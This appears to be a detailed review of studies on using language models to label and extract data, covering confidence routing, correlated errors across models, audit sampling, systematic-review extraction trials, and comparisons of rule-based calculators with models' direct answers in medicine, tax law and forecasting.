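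A threshold chosen on one task may therefore fail on the next, so teams need human labels from each new task to set it. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled examples to set two thresholds, which divide items among a fast model, a slower reasoning model and human experts. With high probability, the average error stays below a limit the user has chosen. In their tests, this cut annotation costs by 78.5 per cent. The remaining errors could still be concentrated in one group, because the limit applies only to the average.

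### Agreement among several models

A team can run several models and send people the items on which the models disagree, instead of relying on one model's confidence. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for labelling historical documents, uses agreement between models for this purpose.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation Using Multi-LLM Consensus*, tested this division of work with three models on 2,770 samples of computer code. People reviewed items when the models disagreed, or when they partly agreed but confidence was low.

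| Task | Best single model, all items | Share sent to people | Accuracy of labels the models agreed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it JavaScript? | 98.6% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Is it for web development? | 92.9% | 6.7% | 95.2% |
| Which of five categories? | 85.7% | 33.3% | 91.5% |
| Name a new category | 45.2% | 67.2% | 83.6% |

On harder tasks, more of the work went to people, as a team would want, but the labels the models agreed on were also less accurate. On the hardest task, about one in six of the accepted labels was wrong, even though three models had agreed on each. People were right on 96 per cent of the items they reviewed in that task. However, they saw the models' answers and reasoning, and the annotators who made the reference labels could also use AI tools. Both may have inflated the results.

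Newer models left a similar gap in a medical extraction task. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro copy 48 facts from each of eight studies of knee surgery. The models agreed on 342 of the 384 entries, and 315 of those were fully correct. The other 27 were incomplete in the same way, often because both models had left out a minor detail. A reviewer who looked only at disagreements would have checked 42 entries and missed those 27.

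The paper's headline claim is that at least one model was fully correct on 95 per cent of entries, but its breakdown adds up to 88 per cent. Someone still has to work out which model is right, whichever figure is correct.

Adding more models helps less than it might seem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate logically. The number of independent votes to which a panel is equivalent is roughly

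number of models / (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and wrong on 29 of those. Independent errors would almost never have produced a unanimous wrong answer. Some of these errors may be debatable, since Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree and treated the majority of 100 human answers as correct.

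*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

Choosing models from different developers seems an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are a and b, the share that both accept is

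a × b + correlation × √(a(1 − a)) × √(b(1 − b))

Suppose two models each accept 10 per cent of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 1 per cent, and disagreement would expose 90 per cent of either model's errors. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2 per cent, and disagreement exposes 58 per cent of the errors. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the share they both accept to 3.3 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one model with another that accepts only 5 per cent of false claims lowers that share slightly more, to 2.9 per cent.

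Gorbett and colleagues measured these average correlations within and across model families, using simple classifiers that extract verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families only lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier, the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Differences in accuracy between the models mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

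Some shared errors can be detected without human labels. If a model labels both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" as true, one of those labels must be wrong. But this check misses the error if the model consistently labels the false statement true and the true one false.

### Auditing the labels that nobody reviews

The main weakness of routing is that people never see the model's confident errors. In the DeepMind experiment, for example, the model made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on the 1,638 sentences left to it. Even if people had reviewed the other 280 perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5 per cent. The best actual result was 91.3 per cent, and about three quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences that no reviewer saw.

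Confidence is least useful when the errors follow a pattern. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examined 400,000 labelled documents, many of them mislabelled because nobody had clearly defined the boundaries between categories. Software for finding such errors typically trains a model on the existing labels and flags labels to which the model assigns a low probability. Here the model learned the mistaken convention and assigned high confidence to the wrong labels.

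Omitted labels are another problem, because a model usually reports confidence only in the labels it assigns. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to label 1,220 sets of changes to instructions for AI agents. Two of the researchers checked 293 sets chosen at random and another 25 that had low-confidence labels. They removed 25 labels and added two in the low-confidence sets, but removed 30 and added 136 in the random sample. Reviewing only the low-confidence labels would have suggested that the model assigned too many labels, when it more often left them out.

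A random audit of accepted labels addresses both problems. It also provides the random human labels needed for the statistical corrections described earlier. In the fact-checking study, checking a random 200 of the 1,638 confident labels would have found about 15 errors, giving an estimated error rate of 7.6 per cent, plus or minus about four points. Roughly 110 errors would have remained among the unchecked labels, but the team would have known to expect them.

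Auditors should work without seeing the model's labels, for the reasons given in the previous section. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark, took this approach to check a sample from 1,400 tasks on which two rounds of language-model checks had agreed. Two people independently reviewed 90 of the tasks, chosen to overrepresent those the models had labelled defective. They overturned two labels, both of which had wrongly marked a task as defective. After adjusting for the uneven sampling, the paper estimates that about 12 of the 1,400 labels (0.85 per cent) were wrong. It does not treat this as an upper limit, because categories with no errors in the sample may still contain some.

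Small audits can give false reassurance. For *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts reviewed the 40 entries a model was least confident about and 24 others chosen at random. They confirmed 35 of the 40 and all 24 of the others, and the paper concludes that the labels were about as accurate as fully manual ones. But if 10 per cent of the labels outside the first 40 had been wrong, a random sample of 24 would have had an 8 per cent chance of containing no errors.

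## Studies of data extraction in working research teams

Most of the experiments so far gave people tasks that researchers had designed for the study. Teams that write systematic reviews have also tested models during their ordinary work. A systematic review combines the results of every study that meets set criteria on a question, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure. Reviewers read each article and fill in a form with facts such as how many patients took part, what treatment they received and how many died. The form can have more than 100 fields per article, and many of the numbers then go into a formula that calculates an average effect.

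### Human extraction as a standard

Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of healthcare, requires two people to extract outcome data independently. Teams with less time often have one person extract the data and another check it. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), the protocol for a planned study, describes both practices and lists omissions, typing mistakes and misreadings as frequent errors.

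Many errors get past these safeguards. *Automating data extraction in meta-research* (Simsa, Buts and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found extraction errors in about two thirds of published meta-analyses. In 7 per cent of cases, the errors changed whether the combined result was statistically significant. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* (Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson, 2025) cites a study of 87 reviewers that found error rates of 28 to 31 per cent, with experienced reviewers doing about as badly as the others.

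A model and a person can disagree about an article without either being wrong. *Hallucination vs interpretation* (Long, Boscardin and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's answers with people's on 17 questions about each of 187 publications. The answers differed in 24.2 per cent of comparisons. In 18.3 per cent of all comparisons the model and the person had interpreted the article differently, in 4.4 per cent the person was wrong, and in 1.5 per cent the model was wrong. These figures cover only disagreements, so they leave out any mistake that the person and the model shared. People agreed with each other no more often than they agreed with the model.

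When a study scores a model against one person's data extraction form, the model loses marks for that person's mistakes and for defensible differences in interpretation. Better studies have someone reread the article to settle the disagreements.

### A comparison inside six live reviews

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-assisted and human-only data extraction in six ongoing systematic reviews. In the AI-assisted arm, a model from Anthropic's Claude family filled in the form and one person checked it, while in the other arm people did everything. The comparison covered 9,341 data elements from 63 studies, and the adjudicators did not know which arm an entry came from.

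| | Model, then a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Elements with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The assisted arm also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Each study had about 148 elements, so the arm's higher accuracy meant three fewer errors per study. Nearly all of that difference was in less serious errors, since both arms made about four major errors per study.

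The lead is also less certain than the published confidence intervals suggest, because they are about as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 elements were independent. Elements from one article share a layout and usually a reader, so their errors tend to occur together. An earlier version of the paper, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concluded that a model can improve accuracy. The journal article more cautiously calls assisted extraction a potentially "viable, more efficient alternative" to human-only methods.

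The two arms gave different entries for 22.8 per cent of elements, but their error rates add up to only 20 per cent, so the adjudicators counted neither of the differing entries as wrong for at least about 3 per cent of elements. Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that judging agreement and classifying errors were partly subjective.

Small tests can show higher accuracy than live reviews. In earlier work by Gartlehner's group, which Simsa and colleagues cite, Claude 2 extracted 160 data elements with 96.3 per cent accuracy. The later study, in live reviews, used newer models and added a human check, yet scored lower. The articles and forms were different, so the lower score does not mean that checking did harm. The later study supports the claim that a person and a model together do at least as well as people alone. It had no arm in which the model's entries went unchecked, so it cannot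 show how many errors the checkers removed or whether they introduced any.

### Wrong entries and missing ones

Omissions were the most common error in both arms. They are harder for a checker to catch than wrong entries. A checker can compare an entry of 120 patients with the number in the article, but to confirm an entry of "not reported" they have to search the text, the tables and perhaps the supplementary files, which is as much work as extracting the value from scratch.

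Checking can therefore change the mix of errors as well as their number. Suppose a model's draft contains five wrong entries and five omissions, and the checker catches four of the wrong entries but only one of the omissions. The number of errors falls from ten to five, but omissions rise from 50 to 80 per cent of the total. Gartlehner's result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since people working without a model also made more omissions than any other kind of error.

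The large gap between sensitivity and positive predictive value in the table also suggests omissions, but wrongly extracted values may contribute to it. The 2026 protocol, which plans a similar comparison, counts a wrong value as a false negative, so it lowers sensitivity just as a blank does.

Several other studies also found that models tend to leave things out. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* (2026) reports a two-year evaluation of AI systems working under expert oversight, covering 51,352 data points. The extracted data had a median accuracy of 100 per cent, but median completeness was 92 per cent. The most common error made by Sercombe's customised version of ChatGPT was to mark a field "not specified" when the article contained the information. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, had three smaller or older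 models extract data from 58 trials and found high precision but poor recall. Prompts that named the outcomes each review needed raised recall by up to 15 per cent, more than asking the model to revise its answer or merging the three models' answers did.

Omissions do the most harm when they depend on the result. In the two-year evaluation, extraction was less complete for studies with several subgroups, dense data or non-significant findings. Suppose a review covers ten equally large trials, five in which a drug lowered blood pressure by ten points and five in which it had no effect. The average effect is five points, but if the model leaves out two of the trials that found no effect, the average rises to 6.25. Every number in the form is still correct, so a checker who looks only at the completed entries will find no errors.

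### The case for full automation

Supporters of full automation can point to otto-SR, a system that screens articles for relevance, extracts their data and assesses their risk of bias. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), it extracted data with 93.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 79.7 per cent for graduate-level researchers. The test covered 4,495 data points from 495 studies in seven published reviews. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* lists o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the extraction model, so a current model might do better. According to the same page, the developers had not released the system publicly as of 2026, which makes it hard for other teams to repeat the test.

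Blinded adjudicators made the reference standard by checking the data that the original reviews had extracted. This is fairer than treating published reviews as correct, since many contain errors, but how fair it is depends on which values the adjudicators checked. Suppose an original review recorded 120 patients where the article gives 102. If otto-SR answers 102, the adjudicators see the disagreement and correct the reference, and otto-SR's answer is counted as correct. But if otto-SR repeats the mistake and a human researcher answers 102, adjudicators who check only the values where otto-SR disagreed with the review will never see this one, and the researcher's correct answer is counted as wrong. Checking every value, or every value on which any party differed, would avoid this bias. The bias would have to be very large to explain the whole gap of 13 points.

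In a 2026 conference abstract with the same title, Cao, who leads the project, describes the comparison as one with traditional dual human workflows and calls otto-SR's performance "superhuman". The human score also needs explaining, because people working without a model in Gartlehner's live reviews were right on 89.0 per cent of elements, nine points more than the people in the otto-SR test. The two studies used different articles and forms, so their scores are not directly comparable, but if the people in the otto-SR test had done as well as Gartlehner's, the system's lead would have been about four points.

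The developers then used otto-SR to redo and update 12 Cochrane reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, while the original teams had found 64. In the new analyses, two reviews gained statistically significant results and one lost significance. Cao reports that the system did this in two days and estimates the equivalent human work at about 12 years. But according to the fuller account, two people verified the screening and extraction before the new analyses. The accuracy test is therefore evidence for a model working alone, but the revised medical findings came from model output that people had checked.

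### Stated facts, numerical outcomes and inferences

Overall accuracy figures combine fields that are easy to extract with fields that are much harder. An article usually gives its country or study design in one place. A numerical outcome may appear for several groups and dates, and the extractor has to choose the right value. For other fields, such as the kind of sample a study used, the extractor may have to infer the answer from the whole text.

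Simsa and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 43 psychology papers. Accuracy ranged from 79.6 to 91.3 per cent and was generally higher for explicit information than for variables that required complicated inference. They measured accuracy against an existing human-coded dataset that they do not regard as error-free, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be the coders'.

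Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested three models from 2024 on 36 studies that Japanese experts had used for guidelines on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, tested Nested Knowledge, a commercial platform, on research into the economic burden of pancreatic cancer. The table compares both studies' results with those for ChatGPT in one of Sercombe's two reviews and for the pair of models that extracted facts about knee surgery (see the previous section).

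| Study | Measure | Higher-scoring fields | Lower-scoring fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivekanantha and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both fully correct | Study characteristics, 100% | Details of the second operation, 69% |
| Sercombe and colleagues | Agreement with a person | Study characteristics, 91% | Statistical results, 77.5% |
| Oami and colleagues | Entries without error | Background, 82–92% | Numerical outcomes, 28–81% |
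| Wang-Silvanto and colleagues | Entries fully correct | Use of healthcare, 84% | Costs, 66%; study characteristics, 63% |

In the first three studies, models did best on descriptive facts. Part of the gap between background entries and outcomes in Oami's study comes from the scoring, because a background entry counted as free of error if about 80 per cent of its information was right, while the numbers in an outcome had to be exact. But the models were also less consistent on outcomes. When Oami and colleagues repeated the extraction in three sessions, the models' background entries matched 76 to 91 per cent of the time and their outcomes 45 to 66 per cent.

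GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did better on clinical outcomes than on details of the second operation, and both were fully correct on 86 per cent of outcome fields. The marking was strict, since an entry with the right average but an incomplete description of the spread counted as only partly correct. But the trainee surgeon who graded the answers had helped make the reference and could see which answers came from the models. The differences between types of field are also uncertain because there were only eight articles.

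The commercial platform fits the pattern less well. Its mean accuracy was 73 per cent, and it did worst on study characteristics, which ought to be easy. It also made more wrong entries (13 per cent) than omissions (8 per cent), and a quarter of its cost entries were wrong. Wang-Silvanto and colleagues used a tagging feature that the company has since revised, so the result may not hold for the current product. It still shows that a team cannot assume that its own tool's errors will mostly be omissions, or that descriptive fields are safe to leave unchecked.

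How articles report a fact can matter more than which model extracts it. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, Vinatier, Freyermuth and colleagues (2026) ran three Llama models on about 300 medical articles. The models reliably identified practices that journals report in standard statements, such as funding and conflicts of interest. They had trouble with practices that were rarer or reported inconsistently, such as sharing computer code, and larger models did not solve this. Much of the difficulty arose before the models were run, when software converted the articles' varied layouts into plain text.

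A closer successor to Gartlehner's comparison was still being planned in June 2026. According to the protocol, the researchers will compare human-only extraction with extraction by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human verifier on 100 trials of treatments for children. An adjudicator will examine only the elements on which the two teams differ, so any mistake they share will count as agreement. The researchers also plan to test whether the model can find and correct its own errors, which it would need to do to work without a verifier.

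### Coding terrorist attacks from news reports

Extraction is harder when the facts are spread over several documents that may contradict each other. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem at the Global Terrorism Database, which records attacks worldwide. The database's experts first sort news reports into event sets, one for each attack. They then read each set and code variables such as the country, the type of attack and the number of people killed.

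The model was far from replacing experts at the first step. The experts made 371 event sets from 500 documents. The best model-based method reproduced 203 of these sets exactly, compared with 12 for the database's existing software.

For the second step, experts coded nine variables for 212 event sets, with and without the model's suggestions. Suggestions reduced coding time by 25 per cent, and the experts adopted them about 60 per cent of the time. Adoption ranged from 92 per cent for the country to 40 per cent for the location, which the instructions had defined only vaguely. Experts who had not seen the suggestions agreed with the model more than 55 per cent of the time, so the experts who saw them would probably have chosen many of the adopted values anyway. They may have chosen some of the others because the model suggested them.

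The models often invented values when the reports gave none. For most of the models tested, recall for "not available" was about 0.25 and precision about 0.5. In 100 cases where the reports gave no death toll, for example, such a model would return "not available" in 25 and a made-up number in the other 75. It would also return "not available" in about 25 cases where the reports did give the number.

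Fabrication was much rarer in the systematic reviews. The instructions may explain part of the difference. Simsa and colleagues told their models to write "check" instead of guessing, which they consider crucial because models otherwise tend to invent an answer when the information is missing. Gu and colleagues found that clearer instructions and more context reduced errors. They also note that the models lacked the database's conventions for telling overlapping categories apart.

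The full title of the study adds that language models are "Not Good Independent Annotators". The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Gu and colleagues tried other models for coding variables and found none significantly better, but those models are old now too. Their conclusion is sound for the models they tested, but it doesn't settle whether current models are good independent annotators. The finding that experts worked faster even with a weak model's suggestions is more likely to hold for newer models.

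### What it costs to check

Checking takes up nearly all the time in assisted extraction. In Sercombe's study, a person needed an average of 36 minutes to extract the data from one article. ChatGPT needed 27 seconds, and a person then spent 13 minutes reviewing its output, so a faster model would have saved almost no time. Model fees are also small. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro processed the eight articles on knee surgery for a total of $3.22.

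Model assistance saved 63 per cent of the time in Sercombe's study but only 25 per cent at the terrorism database, perhaps because the experts there still had to read several reports to establish what had happened. Such figures are rough. Gartlehner and colleagues found it hard to track time consistently. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* (2025) also found that people did better with a model than without one, but its user study had only two participants.

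Checking should take less time if the tool links each value to the passage it came from. Elicit, a company that sells software for systematic reviews, argues that without such links reviewers have to search the article for every value, which uses up much of the time saved. Elicit has a commercial interest in this argument because its software shows the source of each value in one click. But Simsa and colleagues also found that the output was much quicker to inspect when the models quoted the text behind each answer. Neither source gives a timed comparison of checking with and without links.

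A link helps only with fields the model has filled. Suppose the model fills 120 of a form's 150 fields and leaves the other 30 blank. A checker needs 40 seconds to verify an entry without a link, 10 seconds to verify one with a link, and 60 seconds to search for a value the model did not find.

| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Checking 120 entries | 80 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Checking 30 blanks | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
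| Total | 110 minutes | 50 minutes |

Links cut the total checking time by more than half, but blank fields now take up 60 per cent of what remains. A team that skipped the blanks would finish in 20 minutes but miss every omission. Elicit reports that its software matched experienced reviewers in a randomised trial, with a hallucination rate of 1.0 per cent. That rate measures invented content, so a tool with a low rate can still omit a lot.

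A genuine quotation can also support the wrong entry. In Sercombe's study, when ChatGPT inserted incorrect information, it usually came from another part of the paper. For example, ChatGPT gave the number of participants at the start of a study as the number at follow-up. A checker who sees only a sentence containing that number may approve it, so the link needs to lead to the surrounding text or table. Asking for evidence may also change the answers. Vinatier and colleagues stopped asking their Llama models to justify each answer because it altered the answers and took longer. A team that wants quotations should therefore measure the model's accuracy with the quotation request in the prompt.

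For omissions, a second independent extraction is a better check than a link, because one extractor may fill in what the other left blank. *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer* (2026), a systematic review, used a model this way. Two people extracted the data independently, and the team then compared their work with the output of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This saves no human time, but it keeps the human entries free of the model's influence and can expose human mistakes. In Sercombe's two reviews, ChatGPT was right on 18 fields that the human reviewer had got wrong.

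## Comparisons of extraction plus a fixed rule with a direct verdict

Systematic reviews leave the final calculation to a formula. Many other tasks could be divided in the same way, with a model extracting the information and a fixed rule producing the answer, but a model can also read the document and give the answer itself. Comparing the two approaches on the same cases is the most direct test of whether models are better at extracting information than at making decisions.

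*Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* pairs a language model with a formal grammar. The model decided which word a phrase belonged to with 95 per cent accuracy, but it linked only 12.4 per cent of words correctly when it had to produce a sentence's whole grammatical structure. These figures measure different tasks, so they don't show that the combination gets more sentences right than the model alone. Few studies compare extraction plus a rule with a direct verdict using the same model, cases and final question, and even fewer give the model everything the rule contains when it answers directly.

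### A heart score worked by hand

Emergency doctors use the HEART score to judge the risk from chest pain. It gives up to two points for each of five items, and a total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate and 7 or more high. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, describe a man of 47 whose score should be 5:

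| Item | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| History | Slightly suspicious | 0 |
| ECG (heart tracing) | Normal | 0 |
| Age | 47 | 1 |
| Risk factors | Diabetes, high blood pressure, high cholesterol | 2 |
| Troponin (a sign of heart damage) | More than three times the normal limit | 2 |

The note did not mention high cholesterol, but it said that he took atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The extracting model, Qwen3-8B, missed this clue and counted only two risk factors, which earn one point instead of two. The calculator then added the points correctly and returned 4.

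Anyone reading the completed form could see "high cholesterol: no" and compare it with the list of drugs. If the model had answered only "4", a doctor could not tell whether it had missed the clue or added wrongly. The two mistakes could also cancel out if the model missed the clue and then added one point too many.

The model may not have misread the note, because doctors also prescribe these drugs to people with diabetes whose cholesterol is normal. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, accepts "unknown" when a drug is the only evidence of a condition. A program then calculates every score the patient could have. This man's score is 4 or 5, which is moderate risk either way, so nobody needs to ask about his cholesterol. A man of 44 with the same findings would get no point for age and score 3 or 4. His risk could be low or moderate, so the program would prompt for his cholesterol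 status.

### What a calculator can and cannot fix

If a rule needs ten inputs and a model reads each correctly 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it reads all ten correctly in 74 per cent of cases (0.97¹⁰). To get all ten right in 95 per cent of cases, it would need 99.5 per cent accuracy on each input.

A model that answers directly has to read the same ten facts and also apply the rule. If it reads all ten correctly in 74 per cent of cases and applies the rule correctly 90 per cent of the time, it gets everything right in about 66 per cent of cases (0.74 × 0.9). A calculator that applies the rule can recover the eight points lost to misapplying it, but not the 26 lost to misreading, so it has no advantage if the model applies the rule perfectly.

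Multiplying the accuracies of the individual inputs underestimates the accuracy of the final answer, because some misreadings still leave the answer correct. Zhong and colleagues' model matched the reference on 97.47 per cent of inputs, and the calculators needed six inputs on average. If errors were independent, about 14 per cent of the 1,100 test cases would have had at least one wrong input. Only 80 cases, or 7 per cent, had both a misread input and a wrong answer.

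Another 66 answers were wrong although the model had read every input correctly. In one case, the calculator's code checked for "cortisone" before checking for "hydrocortisone". Because the second word contains the first, the code treated hydrocortisone as cortisone and returned a dose of 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg.

### Clinical scores

*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on both extraction and classification. Each model read 30 invented patient notes in Portuguese and English, extracted the risk factors, estimated the ten-year risk of heart disease and chose one of three risk categories. Extraction was nearly perfect, with an F1 of 0.97 to 0.99, but the models' own categories agreed only moderately with those of three cardiologists. The best model, GPT-4o,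 had a weighted kappa of 0.69 (weighted kappa penalises larger disagreements more).

The researchers then put each model's extracted values into a spreadsheet containing the official formula. For the 20 patients to whom the formula applied, kappa was between 0.85 and 0.90 for every model. In their direct answers, ten of the 11 models had underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it, which is the more dangerous error. Those answers were still respectable by human standards, since eight practising doctors working individually had a pooled kappa of 0.52.

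However, the prompt did not include the formula, so the models had to recall it as well as apply it. The spreadsheet therefore supplied the formula as well as reliable arithmetic. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) shows how much a missing rule can matter. Adding the text of the relevant rule to the prompt raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, from 52 to 81.5 per cent on a test of 55 medical calculators. The model still gave the final answer itself, though it could run code in both conditions.

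Zhong and colleagues' results on a corrected version of the same test also suggest that the source of the rule matters more than separating extraction from calculation. After training on the task, Qwen3-8B got 69.5 per cent of answers right when it answered directly and 86.7 per cent when it only extracted the inputs and a calculator applied the rule. But GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, had written the calculators after looking up the rules, and had repaired them when they failed on examples. When GPT-5.5 wrote the calculators without looking anything up or testing them, accuracy was 73.3 per cent, only about four points higher than with direct answers.

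An earlier experiment found a larger benefit from reliable calculators. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* reports that Goodell and colleagues reduced wrong answers from 64 to 4.8 per cent by giving GPT-based agents a calculator made for each task. The calculators worked better than letting the agents look up information or run their own code.

### Tax law

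Tax law allows a fairer comparison because researchers can give the model the full text of the law both when it extracts facts and when it gives a verdict directly. To extract facts, the model translates a description of a taxpayer into Prolog, a logic programming language. A solver then applies the law's rules to these facts to work out the answer.

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested 12 models this way, using rules that people had translated into Prolog. Some questions asked how much tax a person owed, and others asked whether a statement about the person's case was true. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for half the models.

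| Model | Tax owed: direct | Tax owed: solver | True or false: direct | True or false: solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 82 | 83 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42 | 81 | 86 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70 | 83 | 93 | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 88 | 90 | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81 | 88 | 95 | 87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82 | 83 | 94 | 86 |

For all 12 models, the solver did better than the direct answer on amounts but worse on true-or-false questions. The solver's disadvantage was largest on questions without calculations, such as whether someone counts as a dependant. Direct answers to these were right 89 per cent of the time on average, compared with 79 per cent for the solver. An ordinary reader can see that a son living at home is part of the household, but the solver can use this fact only if the model outputs it in exactly the form the rules require.

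The models may have memorised some of the answers they gave directly, because the questions have been public since 2020. When Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed the numbers in both the cases and the law, average accuracy on amounts fell from 58 to 50 per cent for direct answers and from 83 to 80 per cent with the solver. On true-or-false questions that needed calculation, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98 to 73 per cent when it answered directly and stayed at 95 per cent with the solver. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop, since the new false statements were wrong by only 1 to 5 per cent and may have been harder to spot.

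Translating the law by hand is expensive. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, also tested models that had to translate the law themselves. They counted a case as unanswered if the resulting program did not run. These are GPT-5's results on 100 tax calculations:

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 |
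| Two direct answers, accepted only if they agree | 73 | 9 | 18 |
| Model translates the law and the case | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| Model translates the case, law translated by hand | 86 | 9 | 5 |

The hand-translated law gave the best result, but the model also saw five similar cases with their translations, which it did not see when asked for a direct answer. Without this help, asking for a direct answer twice produced fewer errors and more correct answers than using the solver. Results also varied by model. OpenAI's o3 did better with the solver even when it had to translate the law itself (75 right, compared with 56 when answering directly), while DeepSeek-R1 did much better answering directly (74 right, compared with 40 using the solver and the hand-translated law).

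Error counts also don't show how large the errors are. Jurayj and colleagues estimated what wrong answers would cost in overpaid tax and penalties, and charged $270 for each case left unanswered. GPT-5's direct answers cost an average of $299 per case, and the version with hand-translated law cost $16. But Llama 3.3 70B's average cost rose from about $1,100 to $252,000 when it wrote programs, probably because of a few enormous errors. A solver can return an absurd tax bill without flagging it, so such a system also needs a check for implausible results.

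### Predictions

Medical formulas and tax laws are already written, but for predictions researchers usually have to learn the rule from past cases. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote ten yes-or-no questions for each task and answered them for every item. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then learned how much weight to give each answer. The table compares this method with the labels Haiku gave directly and with a regression that used only the words in the text.

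| Task | Words only | Haiku's ten answers | Haiku's own label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 80.0% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Emotion in a comment | 31.3% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Risk that a borrower defaults | 62.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

Haiku's own label was best for news topics, which need little explanation. On loans it did no better than chance, because it labelled about 80 per cent of borrowers risky when about half were. The regressions were trained on 400 labelled examples per task, while Haiku was given none. Even the regression on words beat Haiku's own label on loans, so much of the gain there probably came from the examples.

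Labelled examples do not always give a simple model an advantage. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), a language model given no labelled examples predicted deaths among cancer patients about as well as text classifiers trained on hundreds of labelled records. *CHAIN* (2026) controls for another difference between methods, the number of model calls. With DeepSeek-V3, averaging five direct forecasts raised accuracy only from 60.3 to 60.8 per cent. Another method did better with the same number of calls by organising the evidence by cause and time before calculating a probability.

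Direct forecasts can also look more accurate than they are. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked models whether cancer drug trials would finish or stop early. The score was the chance that a model gave a higher probability of finishing to a trial that finished than to one that stopped early, so guessing scores 0.5. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 on 675 past trials, while a statistical model using facts from the trial registry scored 0.56. But when given only a trial's design, the four models tested could name its exact registry number for 43 to 69 per cent of the trials. GPT-5.5 scored 0.65 on 136 trials whose outcomes became final after its training data ended. No language model extracted the registry facts, so this study tests direct forecasting but not extraction.

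### Facts that do not fit the form

A fixed rule ignores anything it has no field for, and this can matter more than getting the arithmetic right. *AI-Automated Risk Operative Stratification for Severe Aortic Stenosis* (Garin, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studied 231 patients with a badly narrowed heart valve. A team of specialists had judged the risk of operating on each patient, using a standard risk score and the patient's frailty, anatomy and wishes. A fixed threshold on that score agreed with the team about which patients were at high risk 50 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, which read the medical guidelines and a summary of each patient, agreed 90 per cent of the time. Adding the score to the summary lowered GPT-4o's agreement to 82 per cent.

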